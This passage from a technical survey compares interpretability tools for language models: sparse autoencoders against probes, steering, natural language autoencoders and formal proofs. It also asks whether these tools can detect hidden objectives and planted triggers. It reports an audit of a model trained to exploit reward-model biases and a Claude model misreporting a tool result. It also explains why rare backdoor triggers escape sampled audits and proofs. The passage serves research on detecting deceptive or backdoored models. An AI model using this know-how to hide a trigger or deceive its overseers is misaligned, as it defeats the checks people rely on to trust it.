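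*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on concepts taken from the automatic descriptions of Gemma 2 latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. Difference of means detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe with 0.940, but the latents with those descriptions scored only 0.695. Using the labelled examples to pick the best latent raised this to 0.917, so much of the shortfall came from the descriptions. A classifier that only counted words scored almost the same, at 0.914.

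### Why a dictionary can lose to a probe

Dictionaries are trained without labels and favour directions that account for the most variance, so they can miss a signal that a probe trained on labels would keep. Suppose that, along one direction, harmful prompts average +1 and harmless ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe along that direction ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. But if the activation's total variance is 1,000, the direction accounts for only 0.125% of it. Leaving it out of the dictionary hardly affects the reconstruction, and the signal ends up in the reconstruction error.

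Smith and colleagues found evidence of such a loss when they trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score dropped by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones, where the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

This explains only part of the gap, since sparse probes did worse than probes on the full reconstruction. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, and then even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. The latents may also be imprecise, for instance because of absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. A dictionary can also represent a misleading cue as well as it represents the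 real signal, so using few latents doesn't ensure that a probe picks the right ones.

### Quadratic latents as probes

None of these comparisons included the quadratic latents of bilinear autoencoders. A probe that gives each latent a weight cₐ would compute

Σₐ cₐ xᵀWₐx = xᵀ(Σₐ cₐWₐ)x

which is a quadratic function of the activation. Such a probe can separate points on a circle from points near its centre, which no linear probe can do. Researchers with labels could also fit the quadratic function directly, but for the small Qwen model with 1,024 activation entries it would have 524,800 distinct coefficients. A dictionary could reduce the choice to a few ready-made latents, which might help when labels are scarce.

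The fair baseline would then be another nonlinear method, such as the small neural networks that Kantamneni and colleagues included. A test would also need a property that linear probes detect poorly, unlike harmful intent, where the linear probe left almost no room for improvement.

### Steering towards a concept

Wu and colleagues also tested steering by adding a multiple of each method's direction to Gemma's activations while it followed an ordinary instruction. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method can't score well just by repeating the concept.

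Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, did best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means scored much lower but still beat the latents. Picking latents that were better at detecting the concept didn't help.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain why latents that detect a pattern well can be bad for steering. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One latent was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and the model eventually began repeating "school". Another promoted words for hair, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model mention hair in a coherent sentence.

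To find latents of the second kind, they amplify each one while the model reads a neutral phrase, then measure how strongly the model predicts the words that the latent's direction favours. Keeping only the latents that do well on this test gave much better results on the *AxBench* concepts. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
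| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated test without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, repeated test with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is the score from the original test. Compared with their own repeat of that test, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average after selection also excludes every concept whose latent failed the selection test, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts. In a separate experiment, even a lenient threshold removed about 60% of randomly chosen latents. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may therefore find that its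 latent has been removed.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags such as "baseball", kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several sites, latents came close to the fine-tuning score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting. However, the tags are different and often simpler concepts than those in *AxBench*, and the paper reran only prompting and the original latent method for comparison, not fine-tuning. Prompting improved too, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Latents came close to prompting on one of the three ratings, which measured whether the response included the concept.

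These results put latents ahead of difference of means only if one accepts comparisons across different sets of concepts. They do show that latents can do more than the original test suggested, and that much of the difficulty is in choosing the right latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not best, and suggests also using latents whose directions resemble a probe's. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how much steering a latent needs from how closely other latents' directions surround its own. The prediction is only moderately accurate, with rank correlations of at most 0.55 in magnitude, and is weaker in deep layers.

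But the better selection methods often need labels, which removes one of the dictionary's main advantages. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents a kind of controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

In 2025, Peng and others replied to such results by arguing that dictionaries are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. All the tests above start from a named concept. For the hypothetical coding assistant, nobody could train a probe for "violet harbour" unless they already suspected the phrase.

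The question-mark latent was a discovery of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues made another in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent often didn't match the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. The team first noticed the errors through the latent. They later found that logistic regression also detected mislabelled sentences, although the latent was considerably more accurate on them.

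In a third dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. An ordinary probe was again enough to find this, because when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. These cases also began with two labelled groups, so the task was to explain a known contrast, which is easier than searching a model for unknown problems.

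The persona latents that OpenAI found in GPT-4o are better evidence for the discovery argument, because nobody had labelled that concept beforehand. But a dictionary can only reveal concepts it has learned. In a follow-up to the 2025 auditing game, Bricken and others found that automated investigators using a dictionary succeeded when its training data included the invented documents about reward models' biases and failed when it didn't. The dictionary may have mainly been a complicated way to search that data.

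### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the latents with ordinary sentences. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and computes an activation R(z) from it. Training minimises the average of

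‖h − R(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is discrete words, so the error has no gradient with respect to them. For open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that lead to smaller errors. Unmodified copies wrote nonsense, so the Anthropic team first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to the activation. After this training, the two parts together explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%.

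This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. There is little sign of one so far, since reconstruction got only slightly worse when the descriptions were paraphrased, had their points shuffled or were translated into French.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective from the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, using only general text. With the natural language autoencoder, Sonnet could discover that Haiku was exploiting known biases in reward models, even without Haiku's training data. The sparse latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but didn't reliably help Sonnet find their common cause.

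This is the clearest published comparison on a discovery task, and sparse latents did worse, but the result has caveats. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the biases, whereas the sparse dictionary learned everything from general text. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy of it, but would find it harder to know which layer to examine. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, and natural language autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the concept behind them. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that investigators found, and it added nothing when they could search just the pretraining data, where the invented documents were easy to find.

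The method also helped trace the language-switching fault in the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Like the sparse latents, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

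### Invented details and missing circuits

Descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so more training may not lower it. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model believes.

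The verbaliser's descriptions also take a lot of compute. Most of its training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, about 580 GPU-hours. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit. A sparse encoder needs far less compute per transcript, so it could monitor a whole training run, which the verbaliser could not.

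For circuits, the bigger problem is that a description covers one activation and doesn't show how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Researchers also can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence, and the verbaliser might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers who studied Opus 4.6's misreported tool result used the descriptions to form a hypothesis, then checked it with an attribution graph built from sparse latents. They also warn that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe it even when other methods can detect it, which could be the case for "violet harbour".

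Editing a description and reconstructing both versions gives a direction for steering. In the rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" this way changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description captured something the model uses, but it does not explain the computation in between.

### What researchers disagree about

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to their negative results by giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They did not think their own experiment was enough to justify this, but similar results had accumulated on probing, steering and removing knowledge. They reasoned that a method that will eventually make ambitious goals possible should already let people do something useful that they couldn't do before. They thought the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but still wanted to use them to explore unexplained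 failures. They planned to move towards comparing models, studying deliberately deceptive ones and interpreting reasoning. Google DeepMind still released the large *Gemma Scope 2* collection that December.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of 113 datasets, takes a similar view of current dictionaries but says it is reasonable to work on better ones.

Anthropic has continued to use sparse latents alongside natural language autoencoders. In June 2026, its interpretability team described these latents as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. A probe would probably detect any one known concept better, but a single dictionary covers many concepts that nobody has labelled. The auditing test, reported by Anthropic's own researchers, shows that this coverage can fail in important cases.

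Other researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole computation, using methods such as parameter decomposition and polynomial models. For them, a method's performing worse than a probe is weak evidence against it, because even a perfect probe for harmful intent wouldn't show how the model recognises or uses it. A test of immediate usefulness also favours tasks with plentiful labels, which are the easiest for probes. Smith and colleagues doubt that current dictionaries are close to recovering a model's true concepts, or that such concepts necessarily exist. They think an approximate understanding might be enough to catch a deceptive model, and that without practical tests along the way it is hard to tell whether a more ambitious programme is making progress.

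## Can these methods prove that a model has a safety property?

These methods do not yet appear able to prove that a frontier-scale model has a safety property. A proof has to cover every input in a stated set, so auditing samples of a model's behaviour is not enough. Researchers have produced proofs for a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, and for image networks with up to about 273,000 parameters. Bilinear layers allow some further proofs, but their guarantees weaken quickly as layers are added.

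### Stating the property

A proof needs a property that a computer can check, a set of inputs, and a bound that holds for every input in the set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the usual set-up for neural networks. The user writes one condition that defines the allowed inputs and another that defines unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output.

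For a digit classifier, the allowed inputs and unsafe outputs are both easy to define. The allowed inputs might be all images that differ from a particular picture of a 3 by at most 0.01 at every pixel. An output is unsafe if a digit other than 3 gets the highest score.

For the hypothetical coding assistant, the unsafe outputs are programs with a security hole, and no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves securely. Developers could pick a narrower rule that a computer can check, such as never calling a function that runs arbitrary text as a program, but code that obeys the rule may still be insecure.

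"The model never deceives anyone" is much harder to formalise, because deception depends on the model's words, what it represents as true, and why it writes what it does. A rule that reported results must match actual ones is easy to formalise, but it isn't equivalent to a rule against deception. Claude Opus 4.6 broke it by misreporting a tool's result, apparently without aiming to mislead anyone. The rule would also miss a model that misleads people using only true statements.

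One could instead define deception by the model's internals and try to prove that a "deception" latent is never active while the model answers a user. This property is formal, but it describes the latent, which may not match deception exactly. If the latent stays inactive in some cases of deception, as the latent for words starting with S did for some of those words in Gemma, the proof would not cover those cases. The property would also fail in harmless cases, since a deception latent ought to be active when the model summarises a novel about a con artist.

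### Checking every feature

Some interpretability researchers hope to show that a model is safe by listing everything it represents, an approach known as enumerative safety. If a dictionary contained every feature, people could check a finite list instead of endless possible prompts, and confirm that none of the dangerous features affects the model's behaviour in a harmful way.

The list would have to be complete, and researchers build dictionaries from samples of text. Suppose a trigger occurs with probability p at each token, independently of the others. The chance of never seeing it in n tokens is

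(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Goodfire recorded 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking. If a trigger occurs at a rate of one in a billion tokens, the chance of seeing no trigger in a sample of that size is 5%. Finding none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in a billion. At that rate, a service that processes a trillion tokens a day would still encounter the trigger about 1,000 times a day.

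A larger sample lowers the limit only in proportion to its size. Lowering it to one in 10¹⁵ would require 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would occupy Goodfire's ten nodes for about 680 years.

Even that limit applies only to text like the sample. An attacker who knows about "violet harbour" can type it, however rare it is in ordinary text. The same problem affects all evidence from samples, including circuit scores, ablations and the activity records used in audits.

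Even with a complete list of latents, we would still have to check their combinations. The *not-good* latent in Pearce and colleagues' story model depended on negation and negative sentiment together, neither of which is suspicious alone. With 16 million latents there are about 128 trillion pairs, and a harmful behaviour might depend on more than two latents at once.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

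Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of a model's mechanism to prove something about its behaviour. Their transformers read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, a width of 32 and no MLP layers. The statement to be proved is

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

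The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type. The second is a record of running that calculation on a particular model to get b. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. The 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained averaged 99.92% accuracy by this method. But adding one more number to the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and four numbers was the longest input for which they could feasibly test every possibility.

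Shorter proofs use the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 3, 20, 21 and 5, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 21.

The first reduction in work is possible because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. For example, if the model answers correctly on every input made from just 50, 12 and 7, and on every input made from just 50, 30 and 7, it must also answer correctly on the input 50, 12, 30 and 7. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Assuming the worst possible order for these numbers reduces the work further.

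The next saving comes from the attention pattern. A number five below the largest receives about 1/480 as much attention, so what the head copies from it hardly matters. The proof can therefore use one worst-case bound for all such small numbers instead of checking each one. This method leaves out inputs where the two largest numbers are too close together, which were about 7% of inputs for the model Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

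| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also bound the unexplained part of attention without multiplying out its matrices | 31.6% | 2 million |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The last proof uses fewer operations to check the attention scores, but this hardly lowers the total because checking what the head copies still takes a full matrix multiplication.

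Much of the lost accuracy comes from bounding parts separately when they vary together. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 100. The total is always zero, but adding the worst case of each part gives −100, because the first assumes y = 0 and the second assumes y = 100. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them. Without that step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

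### How small errors add up

Any explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left out. In this transformer, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the simple structure they understood, which left four matrices that look like random noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of these four changes the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85 before a standard rescaling, about a quarter of the gap in score that the model puts between neighbouring numbers.

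A proof that avoids comparing the scores one by one needs an upper limit on this error. The largest singular value of the product of the four matrices, which measures how much the product can stretch a vector, gives a limit of 10.7. Multiplying each matrix's largest singular value together gives 43. Using the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries instead takes less computation but gives 2,732.

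Measured in gaps between neighbouring numbers, these limits are about 1.5, 6 and nearly 400. The inputs run only from 0 to 63, so the last limit can't rule out any attention pattern. All three limits are valid, but multiplying separate limits assumes that the worst direction of each matrix lines up with the worst direction of the next. These directions don't line up, but nobody has a shorter explanation of why than multiplying the matrices. A more careful method reduced the limit to 5.7, which is still three times the true error.

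Deeper models would make this worse. If a proof overestimated the error by a factor of two at each of 60 layers, the final limit would be about 10¹⁸ times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, but this would lose the guarantee that makes a proof valuable against an attacker.

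The theorem is also about average accuracy, which cannot rule out a hidden trigger. A proof of at least 95.3% accuracy means the model could still be wrong on about 790,000 inputs, although the models fail on only about 13,000 on average. If one of those 790,000 inputs were the trigger, the proof would still be valid. A safety proof would need to show that no input in the set produces the unsafe output.

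Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models. Some of the short proofs established higher accuracy when the model's attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a promising approach because the proofs account for many of the qualities that make an explanation good. An explanation with a hidden gap would fail this test even if it looked convincing on examples, because the proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

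### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network. They offer three guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** For every input in a region around some test images, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's.
- **Patching robustness.** On the test images themselves, this remains true whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, as long as some input in a region could produce those values.
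- **Minimality.** Nothing can be removed from the circuit without breaking the guarantee.

Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input and treat the pair as one larger network. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time, removing a part only if the verifier confirms that the outputs still cannot differ by more than δ.

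A circuit may not be minimal even if removing any single part breaks it, because removing several parts together may leave the output correct. Suppose a network adds x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, where each input is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output when x₁ is 1, so all three parts look necessary, but removing both copies leaves the output correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen when a circuit has both robustness guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. Adding parts to a valid circuit then never breaks it, and the search ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed.

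The method was tested on four image networks. The table compares two sets of circuits, one chosen by checking sample images and the other chosen by the verifier for input robustness. A circuit is "robust" if the guarantee holds over the whole region, as it did for every verified circuit.

| Images | Parts in the network | Sampled circuits that were robust | Circuit size, sampled and verified | Time per verified circuit |
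|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits matched the network on the images used to choose them, but most failed on some input very close to those images. The language-model circuits described earlier could fail in the same way, since their scores all come from samples. The verified circuits avoided these failures with only a few extra parts, but took thousands of times longer to find.

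However, each region covers only three test images and every change to them of at most 0.001 to 0.015 per pixel, depending on the network. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change for digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the verified circuit grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is so close to the whole network that it explains almost nothing. The tolerance is also generous for digits and objects, where the circuit's score for the correct class may differ from the network's by up to 2, enough to change that class's odds by a factor of about seven.

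A guarantee that a circuit is faithful to the network also doesn't show that the network is safe. If the network misreads a traffic sign, a faithful circuit misreads it too. Researchers would still have to prove that the circuit is safe, which should be easier if it is small. That proof would apply to the network only within the region and tolerance covered by the circuit guarantee.

The traffic-sign network is the largest of these, with about 273,000 parameters, but Kimi K2 Thinking has over three million times as many. Exact verification is hard even for simple networks, because the worst-case time grows extremely quickly with size. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds and left a few percent of their robustness checks undecided. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models but expect verifiers to keep improving.

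Another difficulty with language models is that small regions make much less sense for text than for images. A small region around a token's vector contains infinitely many vectors, but usually no other token's vector. So a region around an ordinary coding prompt would not include the same prompt with "violet harbour" added.

### Exact bounds for one quadratic layer

Polynomials make some worst-case questions easy. Along a chosen output direction, a bilinear layer computes xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Let x be any vector of length at most r, and let λ_max be Q's largest eigenvalue. If λ_max is positive, then

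xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² ≤ λ_max Σᵢ (vᵢ·x)² ≤ λ_max r²

The second step works because the squared projections on all the eigenvectors add up to the squared length of x. A vector of length r along the top eigenvector reaches the limit, so its eigenvalue gives the exact worst case over infinitely many inputs. If no eigenvalue is positive, the maximum is zero, at x = 0.

For example, x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so it can't exceed ½ when x has length at most 1. The largest eigenvalue for *not-good* in the story model was 0.62, so the quadratic score for that latent can't exceed 0.62r² when the input has length at most r. Researchers can establish this bound without running the model on any text, and it holds for any trigger phrase if no vector that the layer receives is longer than r. Normalisation makes it easier to choose r because it fixes the length of each vector, apart from any learned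 rescaling.

The bound applies to a direction inside the model, so it becomes a safety result only if someone can connect that direction to a harmful behaviour. The bound may also be much higher than any value that occurs in practice, because the ball contains vectors that no text produces.

### What happens when layers are stacked

Suppose the first layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂², and the second computes z = y₁y₂. For inputs of length at most 1, the true maximum of z is ¼, reached when x₁² and x₂² are both ½.

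Bounding one layer at a time first gives a correct bound: (y₁, y₂) has length at most 1. The next step bounds y₁y₂ by ½ for vectors of that length, which is twice the true maximum. Reaching ½ requires y₁ and y₂ to be about 0.71 each, but the first layer can't produce this because y₁ + y₂ is at most 1. The ball limits the length of the first layer's output but omits the relation between its entries, much as in the example with y and −y.

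Further quadratic layers magnify the error, because doubling a layer's input quadruples its output. If the estimated radius is 10% too large at one layer, this error alone makes the estimate 21 times too large five layers later, and about 10⁴² times too large after ten. Normalising between layers stops this growth. But if researchers then assume only that the next input has a certain length, they lose any information from the earlier layers about its direction.

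Treating both layers as one polynomial can give a better bound. In the example,

¼(x₁² + x₂²)² − x₁²x₂² = ¼(x₁² − x₂²)²

The right side is a square and so never negative, which proves that x₁²x₂² is at most ¼ whenever x has length at most 1. Computers can search for such identities, but for a degree-four polynomial the general search uses a matrix with one row for every pair of inputs. At a width of 8,192, that is about 34 million rows and 10¹⁵ entries for just two layers. Even the best identity may give a bound above the true maximum, and no known efficient method finds the exact maximum of every degree-four polynomial over a ball. A whole polynomial transformer has a far higher degree, which puts this search out of reach.

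### Comparing a model with a clean copy

A developer who trusts an earlier version of a model could try to prove that the new version still computes the same function. For polynomial models, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* introduces a measure called tensor similarity for this purpose. For two models f and g, it is

E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E‖f(x)‖² E‖g(x)‖²)

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed. Researchers compute these averages exactly from the weights, using the recursion described earlier, so they need neither text nor images. A similarity of 1 proves that one model's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every possible input. This is a genuine guarantee about all inputs, even for a deep polynomial model.

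The paper tests the measure on a hidden trigger. Researchers trained a one-layer bilinear network to read house numbers from photographs, then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and relabelling those images as 9. The diamond then made the network answer 9 in 96% of cases. Its accuracy on normal test images was 81%, so ordinary tests did not reveal the trigger.

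The researchers compared saved versions of the network from before and after the trigger was introduced. For each measure, they took the average similarity between versions from the same period and subtracted the average similarity between versions from different periods. A larger difference means the measure separates the two periods more clearly.

| What was compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
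| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing that the diamond is the trigger. Tensor similarity did better than the other measures that don't require this knowledge, and it also pointed to the affected digit. This is the most encouraging result from any weight-based method for a hidden trigger.

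It still falls well short of verification. Tensor similarity works only on polynomial models, and the developer needs a version saved before the trigger appeared. If "violet harbour" had been in the coding assistant's training data from the start, no clean version would exist. The measure also responds to harmless changes. In another experiment in the same paper, teaching the network to recognise the digit 9 for the first time produced a similar shift. A developer who sees the similarity fall would know that the model had changed, but not whether it has a trigger or what the trigger is. The paper acknowledges that its experiments are better at detecting changes than at tracing them to particular components.

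A high similarity is not reassuring either, unless it is exactly 1. Compare

f(x) = x₁² and g(x) = x₁² + 0.1x₂x₃

For normally distributed inputs, the average of f² is 3, the average of g² is 3.01 and the average of fg is 3. The similarity is therefore 3/√(3 × 3.01), or 0.998. Yet at the input (1, 10, 10), f gives 1 and g gives 11. The extra term barely changes the similarity because x₂ and x₃ are almost never both that large in random inputs.

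In a wide model, a trigger could rely on inputs of ordinary length to which the average gives almost no weight. A random vector with 1,024 entries has a length of about 32, but its projection onto any given direction typically has a size of only about 1. A vector of the same length pointing exactly along that direction has a squared projection about 1,000 times larger.

For a single layer, eigenvalues give the missing worst-case bound. The difference between g and f is 0.1x₂x₃, whose eigenvalues are 0.05, −0.05 and 0, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.05r² on an input of length r. The input (1, 10, 10) has a squared length of 201, so the limit is 10.05, and the actual difference is 10. A developer could use this bound to prove that a retrained layer stays close to the old one on every input up to a given length. For a whole deep model, the difference is again a polynomial of very high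 degree, and the available bounds are as loose as those for the model itself.
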